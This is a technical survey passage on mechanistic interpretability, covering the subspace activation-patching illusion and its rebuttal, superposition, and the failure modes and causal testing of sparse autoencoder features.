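Philosophers of causation call an intervention fat-handed if it changes both its target and something else that affects the outcome by another route. For example, researchers testing whether exercise improves sleep might assign people to a running club, but the club also provides company, which may itself improve sleep. Random assignment doesn't separate the two effects, because everyone who gets the exercise also gets the company.

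Whether an edit is fat-handed depends on which variable the claim is about. Ablating $a_1$ is an exact intervention on that direction, and its measured effect is correct for the direction. The same ablation may be a fat-handed intervention on the French feature, because it can also weaken or strengthen other features that influence the output. More prompts of the same kind make the average effect more precise, but it still combines the effects of all the features the ablation changes.

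However, an edit to one feature can be correct even when it changes the readouts of others. In ordinary runs, a French prompt adds $a_1$ to the activation and so changes the readouts of all features whose directions overlap with $a_1$. An edit that removed exactly $z_1 a_1$ would undo these changes, as it should if the question is how the network would behave without the French feature. An edit is misleading if it removes the wrong amount, or if the researcher attributes its whole effect to later layers reading "French".

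A practical check is to group the prompts by what else they contain. If ablating the supposed French direction affects legal texts and recipes differently, the direction may overlap with features for those topics. The difference could also come from interaction in later layers, so the check can reveal a problem without identifying its cause.

### The subspace illusion

Even a direction that a researcher finds by its effect on the output can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that patching a direction can produce the expected change in behaviour through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Patching a direction $v$ of length 1 replaces only the part of the activation along $v$:

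$$h' = h + (v\cdot h^* - v\cdot h)\,v ,$$

where $h$ is the current activation and $h^*$ is the one from the other prompt. To change the output as intended, the patch needs activations that differ along $v$ and an output that responds to movement along $v$. These two properties can come from different directions.

Let $u$ be an idle direction, which tracks the information but has no effect on later layers. Let $q$ be a dormant direction, which has the same value on both prompts but would change the output if something moved it. If $u$ and $q$ are perpendicular and have length 1, let $v = (u+q)/\sqrt2$. Since $q\cdot h^* = q\cdot h$, the patched activation is

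$$h' = h + \tfrac12\,\big[u\cdot(h^* - h)\big]\,(u + q) .$$

The difference along $u$ has moved the activation along $q$, and this changes the output. Patching $u$ or $q$ alone would leave the output unchanged. Equal shares of $u$ and $q$ are the most effective, because for $v = u\cos\alpha + q\sin\alpha$ the movement along $q$ is proportional to $\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees.

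Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that turns an input $x$ into three hidden values, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The first value is idle, the second is dormant and the third carries $x$ to the output. Patching along $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ from a run with $x = 5$ into a run with $x = 1$ changes the hidden values from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$. The output becomes 5, the same as if the third value had been patched.

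Makelov and colleagues then looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task, where the S-inhibition heads send the name movers a signal for whether the repeated name came first or second. To find a direction for this signal, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which runs gradient descent to find the direction whose patch best makes the model behave as if the names had traded places. They searched the residual stream after layer 8, where the signal has to pass, and the hidden neurons of the MLP in layer 8, which has no significant role in the known circuit. The MLP has 3,072 hidden neurons but only 768 output dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space have no effect on its output.

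The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the right and wrong names. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| That direction without its idle part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
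| The idle part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

(No direction in the residual stream is idle for all later layers, so there they counted a direction as idle if the three name movers' queries ignore it.)

Removing the idle part makes little difference in the residual stream but eliminates 71% of the effect in the MLP. Patching the whole MLP layer slightly helps the model. Makelov and colleagues consider it unlikely that the MLP instead carries the signal along two directions that normally cancel, since their argument implies that such pairs would exist in nearly every MLP between two communicating components.

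The strongest evidence comes from an MLP with random weights. DAS was run on its hidden neurons, and the change that the patch caused in its output was added to the real MLP's output. DAS found a direction with an even larger effect than before, although the random MLP can't have learned anything about names.

In the conference version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) explain why they expect the illusion to be common. When two components communicate through the residual stream, the hidden neurons of an MLP between them also receive the information, even if the MLP doesn't use it. The MLP's output weights can write in any direction of the stream, including the one that the second component reads. A search for an effective patch in the hidden neurons can therefore combine the information they receive with their ability to write in that direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend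 searching in the residual stream instead, and checking by other means how a direction works.

The illusion may also explain why researchers can often change a fact a model recalls, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, by editing an MLP that doesn't appear to store it. In GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues changed the model's answers by patching one direction in an MLP, although patching the whole MLP had a negligible effect. They also showed that such a patch corresponds to a small edit of the MLP's weights.

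### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that natural activations generally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a genuine direction can have a component that has no effect on those layers. Several of them had developed DAS, and Geiger was also an author of the conference version of Makelov et al.'s paper.

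Their example is the third hidden value in the toy network, which both sides accept as genuine. Part of its direction $(0,0,1)$ is idle, because moving along $(0,-1,2)$ leaves $2h_2 + h_3$ unchanged. Without that part, patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5, so the change is 0.8 instead of 4, or 20% of the original effect. The genuine direction would therefore count as an illusion by this test.

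The 20% depends on the length of the remaining vector. The patching formula requires a direction of length 1, and this vector is shorter. In this network, rescaling it to length 1 restores the full effect, and the output is 5 again, although Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss even larger. Rescaling also restores the full effect for the illusory direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, because without its idle part it also points along $(0,2,1)$. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues themselves call the network's distinction between genuine and illusory directions artificial, because rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles.

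Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. When they repeated the search, patching in the residual stream produced the intended name 70% of the time, but patching in the MLP did so only 4% of the time. They interpret the MLP result as a failure to find anything relevant. They add that the logit difference can halve without any change in behaviour, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025.

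But GPT-2 was not close to such a tie. Its average logit difference was about 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1 for the right name, and a 46.7% reduction lowers those odds to roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues point out that four heads write the position signal, so changing one component often won't change the answer. The results of Wu and colleagues support this. Each individual head in layer 8 also scored 0%, including the two that earlier work had found to carry the signal, while the combined output of all the layer's heads scored about 48%. A low score therefore doesn't show that a component is irrelevant.

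Their criticism of the experiment on facts is more convincing. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may do nothing more than produce one particular answer. The conference version says the effect seems strongest when a direction overfits a small dataset. Overfitting doesn't explain the result on the indirect-object task, where they tested the direction on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

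Wu and colleagues are right that the effect of a patched direction is a real fact about the network. But this effect doesn't show that the MLP normally passes on the order of the names, and the random-weights experiment is good evidence that it doesn't.

### Evidence from trained networks

The toy networks show that superposition can arise, but Elhage and colleagues warn that it's very unclear what carries over to real ones. The simplest argument that superposition also occurs in real networks is that they have more features to represent than dimensions. GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions in its residual stream, and a language model probably distinguishes far more than 768 people, places, languages and topics. If each has its own direction, many of those directions must overlap.

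The argument depends on the assumption that features are directions. Elhage and colleagues support this assumption with results such as word vectors in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to "queen". But a network could also represent some properties as combinations of others, or nonlinearly, and would then need fewer directions.

Neurons that respond to unrelated things are weaker evidence, because they also occur when feature directions are perpendicular but not aligned with the neurons. Large numbers of interpretable SAE latents are also inconclusive. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions stayed close to their random starting values scored close to fully trained SAEs on several standard evaluations.

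Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026) tested a more specific prediction in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*. Two networks can represent the same features in different directions, which makes standard measures underestimate the networks' similarity. If the directions are random and there are many more features ($n$) than neurons ($d$), the expected similarity is about $d/n$. Two networks with the same 10,000 features in 1,000 neurons would score only about 0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical. Recovering the features should reveal this similarity.

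Liu and colleagues trained SAEs on pretrained vision and language models and found that the latents were more similar across models than the raw activations were, which they call "consistent with superposition". The result isn't decisive, because an SAE also discards whatever it can't reconstruct, and that could raise the similarity even without superposition.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* tests the effects of superposition directly by varying it in toy networks with 100 features and 20 hidden units. Changing the amount of superposition changed the networks' robustness to small, misleading alterations of the input, and changing their robustness changed the amount of superposition. Nobody can yet measure superposition exactly in a language model, because its true features are unknown.

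## Separating superposed features by sparsity

When $n$ features share $d < n$ dimensions, the equation $h = Az$ has more unknown strengths than coordinates, so infinitely many combinations of features fit each activation. But if only a few features are active at once, most strengths are zero, and often only one combination this sparse fits. Sparsity can therefore separate features that can't be detected from the covariances.

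### How many features can be active at once

Suppose a researcher knows the feature directions, all of length 1, and let $\mu$ be the largest dot product between any two of them, ignoring signs. If two different combinations of at most $k$ features gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave at most $2k$ directions that cancel:

$$c_1a_1 + c_2a_2 + \dots + c_sa_s = 0, \qquad s \le 2k .$$

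Number the directions so that $c_1$ is the largest coefficient in size, and take the dot product of the equation with $a_1$. The first term gives $c_1$, and each of the other $s-1$ terms is at most $\mu|c_1|$ in size. They can cancel the first term only if $(s-1)\mu \ge 1$, which means $s \ge 1 + 1/\mu$. The combination is therefore unique whenever

$$k < \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac1\mu\right).$$

For three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, $\mu = 0.5$ and the bound is 1.5, so recovery is guaranteed only when one feature is active. Recovery can fail with two because $a_1 + a_2 = -a_3$, so features 1 and 2 at strength 1 give the same activation as feature 3 at strength −1. If strengths can't be negative, any two active features can be separated, but the activations of all three at equal strength still sum to zero.

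For 10,000 directions in 1,000 dimensions, the smallest possible value of $\mu$ follows from the Welch bound, which Shi and colleagues give as

$$\mu \ge \sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}} \approx 0.030 .$$

At that value, any 17 features can be active at once. Random directions would have a largest overlap of about 0.18, which guarantees this for only three features.

These worst-case guarantees cover every set of active features and every choice of strengths. A stricter condition on the directions, the restricted isometry property, allows many more active features. It requires every small set of directions to be nearly perpendicular as a group, and suitable random directions satisfy it with high probability. The number of dimensions needed then grows like $k\log(n/k)$, so the number of active features can grow almost in proportion to $d$, rather than only with $\sqrt d$ as in the guarantee from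 $\mu$.

Once the right combination is known to be unique, a standard way to find it is basis pursuit, which picks the strengths with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that satisfy $Az = h$. A single linear readout does much worse. In the earlier example of two features sharing one neuron, $h = z_1 - z_2$. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, a ReLU readout explains about 95% of each feature's variance, by the formulas of Shi and colleagues. The best linear readout explains 50%, however sparse the features are.

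### Sparse autoencoders

In a trained network, nobody knows the directions, so a method has to learn them along with the strengths. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) does both with two simple maps:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + c\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}f + b .$$

The encoder turns the activation $h$ into the latents $f$, usually many more of them than $h$ has dimensions. The decoder adds up the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$, each weighted by its latent, to give the reconstruction $\hat h$. These columns form the dictionary, and each is a candidate for a feature direction. In the original version, training minimises

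$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i .$$

The second term, an L1 penalty, keeps most latents at zero but also makes the active ones too small. For a single feature with strength 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which is smallest at $f = 1 - \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$, the latent's value is 0.9.

The TopK version keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero, so the researcher chooses the sparsity directly instead of through a penalty. BatchTopK fixes only the average number of latents kept per input across a batch, so complicated inputs get more latents than simple ones.

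All these encoders are weaker than basis pursuit, even when the dictionary is exactly right. In the plane with three directions, latent 1 should equal 1 for the activations $a_1$, $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 + a_3$. These three points don't lie on a line, so a linear function that equals 1 at all three must equal 1 everywhere, including at activations without feature 1. So no ReLU encoder can be correct for every case with one or two active features. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) argues more generally that the usual near-linear encoder isn't expressive enough to reach the solutions that recovery theorems cover.

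### When the learned directions are the true ones

The bound on $k$ assumes known directions, and learning them requires further assumptions. A low loss is not enough to show that the learned directions are correct, and finding many latents is not evidence of many features. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment by Makelov and others in which the data consisted of two round clusters in 100 dimensions, so two latents would have described the data completely. Yet a dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two for every penalty weight up to about 7.

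*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) cites two positive results. Cui et al. (2026) show that SAEs recover features that are extremely sparse and whose directions have no positive dot products with each other. This is a severe restriction, because $d$ dimensions have room for at most $2d$ such directions, and the pentagon of the toy models violates it. Tang et al. (2025) show that only the true features minimise an approximation of the loss that is valid when features are sparse enough.

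It is an open question whether such conditions hold in a language model. A researcher can compute the overlaps within a learned dictionary, but if the dictionary is wrong, they are little evidence of the overlaps between the true directions. According to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, it is also poorly understood whether SAEs learn dictionaries that allow even the feature strengths to be uniquely recovered.

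### Features that are active on most inputs

Every active feature counts towards $k$. If a text always has a language, a register, a topic and a position in the document, and these are separate features, they use up part of the limit and leave less of it for rare features.

An SAE can represent an on-off feature sparsely even when the feature is usually on. If the feature is on for 90% of inputs, the SAE can add its direction to the bias $b$ and use a latent with the opposite direction to signal its absence, so that the latent is active on only 10% of inputs. This doesn't work for a feature whose strength varies continuously across all inputs. Some latent has to be active on every input to track the feature, and an L1 penalty then applies each time. Training may leave part of the variation unexplained to reduce that penalty.

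Gao and others, as reported by Shi and colleagues, measured how reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows. Their fitted exponents imply that doubling the number of latents cuts the width-dependent part of the error by about 16% for activations from GPT-2 small. The cut is less than 3% for normally distributed random data with the same number of dimensions, which varies densely in every direction. A larger dictionary would therefore barely reduce the error from a dense part of the activations, though the test doesn't show how large that part is in GPT-2.

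### Features that occur together

When a dictionary has too few latents, a latent for one feature also picks up other features that tend to occur with it. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this hedging and attributes it to the reconstruction term of the loss.

The mechanism is easy to derive for two features with perpendicular directions and an SAE with one latent that fires when feature 1 is active. When the latent is off, the best reconstruction is the average activation without feature 1. When it is on, the best reconstruction is the average activation with feature 1. The latent has to supply the difference between these averages, so its direction is

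$$a_1 + \big[P(2\mid 1) - P(2\mid \text{not }1)\big]\,a_2 ,$$

where $P(2\mid 1)$ is the probability that feature 2 is active when feature 1 is. This is the pattern of change that usually accompanies feature 1, the same pattern that produced the omitted-variable term in probe coefficients. Correlation between features therefore biases a learned direction much as it biases a regression.

Chanin and colleagues trained such SAEs on artificial activations in 50 dimensions. The table compares their findings with the formula.

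| Relation between the features | $P(2\mid 1)$ | $P(2\mid \text{not }1)$ | Predicted share of $a_2$ | Share of $a_2$ in the trained latent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | None |
| Feature 2 occurs only with feature 1 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | About 0.25 |
| Positively correlated | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | Positive with a weak L1 penalty, none with a strong one |
| Negatively correlated | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 | Negative |

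The share in the second row is probably above 0.2 because the encoder also mixes in feature 2, so the latent responds more strongly when both features are present. A stronger penalty removed the mixing only when the features were positively correlated. In that case, mixing makes the latent fire on extra inputs, which the penalty discourages. In the second and fourth rows, mixing doesn't add inputs on which the latent fires, so the penalty doesn't discourage it.

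With two latents, the SAE learned both correlated features correctly, so correlation is harmless in this toy setting when the dictionary is wide enough. This does not carry over to language models, because even very wide SAEs seem to miss features, and nearly every feature is probably correlated with some of the missing ones.

Chanin and colleagues looked for hedging in SAEs they trained on the language model Gemma-2-2B. They added 64 latents to each SAE and continued training, and also continued training the original SAEs on the same text. If the old latents contained parts of the features that the new latents took over, the old directions should have moved within the space spanned by the new ones. To allow for chance, they subtracted the movement within the space spanned by 64 random directions.

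The remaining movement was much larger for dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer than for wider ones, but it stayed above zero even with 65,536. Hedging predicts this trend with width. The nonzero value at 65,536 latents is weaker evidence, because random directions are a lenient baseline. Activations vary far more in some directions than in others, so any two sets of learned directions are likely to overlap more than a learned set and a random one.

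### General and specific features

A wider dictionary creates a different problem when one feature implies another. For example, every occurrence of "short" is also an occurrence of a word beginning with S. The correct description of "short" uses two latents, one for the letter and one for the word, but an SAE can reduce its sparsity penalty by using only one.

Let $a_1$ be the direction for the initial S and $a_2$ the perpendicular direction for "short", both with strength 1. The SAE can change the encoder of the first latent from $a_1$ to $a_1 - a_2$, and the decoder of the second from $a_2$ to $a_1 + a_2$. On "short", the first latent is then $1 - 1 = 0$, and the second supplies both directions. The reconstruction remains perfect, but the penalty on this word falls from $2\lambda$ to $\lambda$. (If every dictionary column must have length 1, the second latent must be about 1.41, so the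 penalty falls only to about $1.41\lambda$.) This effect, called feature absorption, occurs here with perpendicular directions, so superposition is not its cause.

Shi and colleagues describe a case that Chanin and others found in Gemma-2-2B. One latent detected words beginning with S with an F1 score of 0.81, but it did not activate on "short". On that word, a latent for "short" carried the information about the first letter instead. Setting this latent to zero lowered the model's preference for the right letter by more than 6 logits, and no other latent had an effect above 0.5. The effect vanished when they removed the part of the latent's direction that they had identified with a probe for the letter S.

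This is convincing evidence for one latent, but how often absorption happens is less certain. In a survey of many SAEs, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with width and sparsity. However, the measure depends on three hand-set thresholds, has no estimated false-positive rate, and covers only first letters.

For measuring a feature's effect, absorption is worse than noise. Ablating the latent for S leaves the information about the first letter of "short" intact, while ablating the latent for "short" removes that information too. The examples on which the S latent is most active wouldn't reveal the problem, because they all begin with S.

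Narrowing the dictionary isn't a remedy, because it increases hedging. Chanin and colleagues describe several differences between the two problems, as follows.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the loss responsible | Sparsity penalty | Reconstruction error |
| Relation required | One feature implies another | Any correlation |
| Features with their own latent | Both | Only one |
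| Effect on encoder and decoder | Different | The same |
| Gets worse with | A wider dictionary | A narrower dictionary |

Matryoshka SAEs are meant to prevent absorption. The first latents in the dictionary must reconstruct the activation alone, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. Because the later, more specific latents can't fill in for the early ones, training encourages the early ones to stay active on every example of a general feature. In one comparison that Shi and colleagues cite, absorption fell from 0.49 to 0.05, and explained variance fell by two percentage points. But each early group is in effect a very narrow SAE, so it is more prone to hedging. Chanin and colleagues improved the balance between absorption and hedging by changing each group's weight in the loss, but didn't eliminate either problem.

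### Features with several dimensions

Each latent has one direction and one strength, so a single latent cannot represent some features. For example, Shi and colleagues report that Engels and others found that GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week as points around a circle. Two coordinates describe a circle exactly, but both vary from day to day, so neither is sparse. An SAE can instead cover the circle with many latents, each active on a short arc. With 12 evenly spaced directions and one active at a time, up to 6.7% of a point's squared length remains unexplained. Adding latents reduces this error but does not bring the SAE closer to describing the circle with two coordinates.

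A researcher who inspects such a dictionary would find an apparently clean latent for Wednesday and might not notice the circle. Bhalla and others found this kind of covering with five SAE designs in Llama-3.1-8B. As they allowed more latents, the explained variance of curved features, such as years, kept rising even after the latents far outnumbered the dimensions the feature occupied.

Researchers still dispute whether the circle is itself a feature. Prieto and others produced a similar circle by compressing twelve correlated one-dimensional features into fewer dimensions. On that account, a separate latent for each month would be correct, and the circle would result from how the network compresses the features.

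### Factors that are always active

Activations can also vary in several dimensions on every input without any superposition. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, built training data from five hidden processes running in parallel, so they knew what a network would need to represent. At each step, each of three processes emitted one of three symbols, and each of the other two emitted one of four. Each combination of five symbols became a single token, which gave a vocabulary of 432 tokens (plus a start token). The transformer received only these tokens, with no indication that they had parts.

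To predict such data, a model needs to summarise what the past tokens reveal about each process. Two numbers per process are enough. For a process with three hidden states, for example, they are the probabilities of the states, which add up to 1. A model that tracks the processes separately therefore needs

$$5 \times 2 = 10 \text{ dimensions,}$$

whereas one that tracks every combination of states needs $3^5 - 1 = 242$. Both descriptions predict equally well if the processes are independent.

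After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance of the activations. Separate tracking would take 10 dimensions, and joint tracking would take 135. The main network had only 120 dimensions, too few for joint tracking, but Shai and colleagues found qualitatively similar results with 480 dimensions.

They then varied one process at a time and kept the symbols of the other four fixed. The activations needed 14 dimensions in total when each process was counted separately and 12 when all five were pooled, so the five subspaces were close to perpendicular. Before training, the subspaces overlapped heavily.

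A further test replaced some tokens with random ones. This links the model's uncertainty about the processes, so tracking each process separately loses information. The networks still reached about 10 dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to that number when 20% of the tokens were random, but with more noise they later expanded into more dimensions.

These networks violate the sparsity assumption, since all ten numbers vary on almost every input. They would also be easy to intervene on, because an edit within one subspace barely affects the others, but the subspaces are hard to find. Shai and colleagues found them by controlling the hidden processes, which nobody can do for ordinary text, and they note that there are still no methods for finding the subspaces without such control. Principal components reveal the ten-dimensional space but don't necessarily show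 which directions belong to the same process.

Independent component analysis, which looks for statistically independent sources instead of sparse ones, might help in this case. But its conventional form can't separate features in superposition because, as Shi and colleagues point out, it returns at most as many directions as there are dimensions. It's unclear how far the result extends to language models, which have to track far more than five things, many of them relevant only occasionally.

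### Structure left in the reconstruction error

An SAE's error, $\varepsilon(h) = h - \hat h$, is the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) kept the errors as separate components when they looked for the latents responsible for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. About 100 components in the smaller model and 500 in the larger one accounted for most of the performance. But removing the errors of the residual-stream SAEs severely hurt performance, while removing the errors in the attention and MLP layers did less damage.

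Missing features may not cause all of the damage, because removing errors at many layers at once also gives later layers activations they never normally receive. Still, the errors are not just noise. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and others predicted part of the error vector from the activation with a linear regression, which explained between 15% and 72% of the variance, averaged over coordinates, depending on the SAE.

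Larger dictionaries reduce the error only slowly. For one layer of Gemma-2-9B, Engels and others fitted the unexplained fraction of the variance for a dictionary with $N$ latents as

$$0.186 + 2.708\,N^{-0.317} .$$

The formula gives about 31% for 16,000 latents and 22% for a million. The limit of 18.6% is an extrapolation, so it doesn't prove that lower values are impossible, and another kind of dictionary might reach them.

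Information can also bypass the latents through the SAE's reconstruction error, much as it can bypass a head through the skip connection. If a researcher ablates a latent but leaves the error unchanged, any part of the feature that the SAE failed to capture still reaches the later layers.

### Learning from what changes between two texts

Sparsity can also apply to changes between inputs. Two sentences may each involve hundreds of features but differ in only three. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) uses this sparsity to learn directions from pairs of texts, without labels for what changed. One example pairs "pretty pink round matte frame" with "ugly grey round metallic frame", which differ in three of five respects.

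If activations are linear in the concepts, everything the two texts share cancels when one activation is subtracted from the other:

$$\tilde h - h = A_V\,\delta .$$

Here $V$ is the set of concepts that change in some pairs, $A_V$ contains their directions, and $\delta$ contains the changes in their strengths. A concept can be active in every text and still change in only a few pairs. The autoencoder encodes and decodes these differences with linear maps plus constants, without a ReLU. It minimises the reconstruction error subject to a limit $\beta$ on the average number of nonzero latents.

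Without the limit, Joshi and colleagues prove only that the latents are some invertible mixture of the true changes, and the limit rules out the mixtures. Suppose half of the pairs change only concept 1 and the other half change only concept 2. The correct latents are $(\delta_1, \delta_2)$, with one nonzero entry in every pair. The mixture $(\delta_1+\delta_2,\ \delta_2)$ reconstructs the differences equally well, but it has two nonzero entries whenever concept 2 changes, so it averages 1.5 nonzero entries per pair, which exceeds the limit of $\beta = 1$. Joshi and colleagues prove that, in general, every mixture raises this average unless it only reorders and rescales the latents.

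If every pair changes both concepts by independent amounts, the correct latents have two nonzero entries, and so does almost every mixture. The sparsity limit can't distinguish them, so the concepts stay merged. If the two concepts instead change in a fixed ratio, the differences lie on a single line, and the autoencoder can learn only that line.

To exclude such cases, the theorem requires that, for each concept in $V$, every other concept in $V$ changes in at least one pair where the first stays the same. Concepts can satisfy this without ever changing alone. For example, three concepts that always change two at a time satisfy it, because for any two of them there are pairs in which only one of the two changes. The concepts may also be correlated.

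The other assumptions are harder to meet. $A_V$ has to be injective, meaning that no two sets of changes give the same difference, so the number of varying concepts can't exceed the number of dimensions. The method therefore avoids superposition among the changing concepts instead of resolving it. Joshi and colleagues argue that around 1,000 dimensions leave room for many concepts, and they suggest pairing sentences from Wikipedia articles as an easy source of data. But far more than 1,000 concepts might vary across a large collection of such pairs.

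The theorem also requires $\beta$ to equal the true average number of changes, which a researcher wouldn't normally know. It limits the number of nonzero latents, whereas training limits their absolute size. Joshi and colleagues report that the method recovered concepts in several language datasets and did better than SAEs in many settings. A researcher can stay closer to the conditions of the proof by writing pairs that vary only a limited list of properties, but the method will then find only concepts related to that list.

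## Testing interventions on recovered features

Researchers can ablate or steer an SAE latent as easily as a neuron, but the effect they measure may differ from that of the feature the latent is named after. The clearest tests of whether the two effects match use networks or texts whose features are known in advance.

### Latents that match a feature but never fire

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, ran such a test on a toy network that had to reconstruct 32 features from eight dimensions. Each feature was active on 5% of inputs and mattered slightly less to the loss than the one before. The network dropped the ten least important features and represented the other 22.

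The usual test of an SAE compares directions. A feature counts as recovered if some decoder column has a cosine similarity of at least 0.9 with it, ignoring the sign. (For directions of length 1, cosine similarity is the dot product.) But the encoder determines when a latent is active, and this test ignores the encoder. Bal therefore also measured the fired fraction, which is the share of inputs containing the feature on which the matching latent is active, and the ablation specificity:

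$$\frac{\text{average fall in the network's output for the feature}}{\text{average size of the change in its other outputs}} .$$

If ablating a latent lowers the feature's output by 0.5 and changes the other features' outputs by 0.005 on average, the specificity is 100. A value near 1 means the ablation affected the feature about as much as it affected the others on average. Steering specificity is the same ratio, measured when the feature is absent and the researcher forces the latent on.

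Bal compared two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, one keeping four latents per input and the other 13. After the first runs, Bal repeated the training and the tests with a deterministic procedure, which gave these results:

| | Four latents per input | 13 latents per input |
|---|---|---|
| Features recovered, of 22 | 22 | 18 |
| Recovered, but the latent never fires | 2 (9%) | 3 (17%) |
| Median ablation specificity (95% interval) | 133.8 (107.0–167.4) | 68.3 (22.0–105.9) |
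| Median steering specificity | 37.7 | 16.9 |

The paper's much higher headline figure, 77% of the features that passed the 0.9 threshold, comes from the first run of the second SAE, where 17 of the 22 best matches never fired. But those 22 include matches of any quality, and Bal identifies only one of the 17 as having passed the threshold. The repeated run, with 3 of 18, gives better evidence about recovered features, though one training run per SAE is too few to estimate a rate.

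All five inert matches in the table arise because ignoring the sign of the cosine matches a latent to a feature that points in the opposite direction. In the first SAE, for example, features 1 and 8 have almost exactly opposite directions, with a cosine of −0.9998. One latent points along feature 1 and fires whenever that feature is present. If the sign is ignored, the same latent also matches feature 8, with a cosine of 0.9997. But on inputs with feature 8, the latent's ReLU receives a negative value, so the latent stays at zero and ablating it changes nothing.

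Better training doesn't solve this problem, because a better SAE would match the shared axis even more closely. Requiring a positive cosine would exclude all five matches. Bal reports only the closest latent for each feature. Another latent may well point along feature 8 and work normally, because the SAE must somehow reconstruct feature 8 and its latents can't be negative.

Other latents stay inactive because TopK selects different ones, which seems to explain most of the 17 cases in the first run. Thirteen latents are more than enough for eight dimensions, so this SAE can reconstruct activations well in many ways without recovering the features. Over three earlier training runs, it recovered an average of only 11% of the features, compared with 100% for the SAE with four latents, even though its reconstruction error was about 34 times lower.

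Steering gave a different result for the opposite pairs. Forcing the shared latent to a negative value raised the output for feature 8 with a specificity of 310. Bal concludes that a latent can be useless for monitoring a feature and still work well for steering it. However, the encoder never produces negative values, and subtracting feature 1's direction is the same as adding feature 8's, so the result mostly confirms what the cosine had already shown.

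Bal also measured all the specificities with one feature active at a time. The example of three features in a plane showed that this is the easiest case.

A trial on a published SAE for GPT-2 small was less clear. For each of 83 concepts, Bal wrote eight prompts with the concept and eight without it, and used the difference between their average activations as the concept's direction. Only seven concepts had a latent whose cosine with that direction was at least 0.5, and one of the seven latents never fired. The median ablation specificity was 1.63, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.34, so the ablations may not have been specific at all. One latent was the closest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Sixteen prompts give only a rough estimate of a direction in 768 dimensions, so the poor matches could be due to the estimated directions as well as the SAE.

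### Steering one concept and measuring the others

Nobody knows all the features of a language model, but researchers can generate text with some known concepts. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) used a grammar to generate 382,459 sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain. For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is active, present, positive and about science. They varied how often positive sentiment and science occurred together to set the correlation between the two at levels from 0 to 1.

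They trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B for these sentences. These included ReLU and TopK SAEs, sparse shift autoencoders (which learn from differences between texts) and SpADE (which activates latents according to their distance from the activation). For comparison, they tested linear probes, single neurons, an untrained SAE and published SAEs trained on ordinary text.

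They scored recovery with the mean correlation coefficient. For each value of a concept, such as "past" for tense, they found the latent whose activation correlated most strongly with it in the training data. They then measured these correlations on 1,007 new sentences in which the concepts were independent, and averaged them. A score of 1 would mean each value has a single latent that correlates perfectly with it.

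Probes scored highest, usually by a wide margin, until the training correlation reached 0.9, after which they got much worse. Sparse shift autoencoders and TopK SAEs did best among the methods trained without labels. SpADE's score was stable up to a correlation of 0.5 and then fell. The published SAEs did about as well as the best ones trained on the generated sentences. The results were similar when past tense and passive voice were the correlated pair, except that the published SAEs were far better at recovering past tense.

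The sparse shift autoencoders' scores stayed level even when the correlation between concepts was 1. Mueller and colleagues say the method's theory predicts this, but that seems wrong, because the theorem requires each concept to change in some pairs where the other stays the same. They themselves note that no method can separate perfectly correlated concepts without further assumptions. The scores may have stayed level because the latents tracked particular words, which still varied when the concepts did not.

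Two further scores show why no method recovered the concepts perfectly. Let $P_{ij}$ be the share of latent $i$'s predictive importance that belongs to concept $j$. With $K$ concepts, the latent's disentanglement is

$$D_i = 1 + \sum_j P_{ij}\log_K P_{ij} .$$

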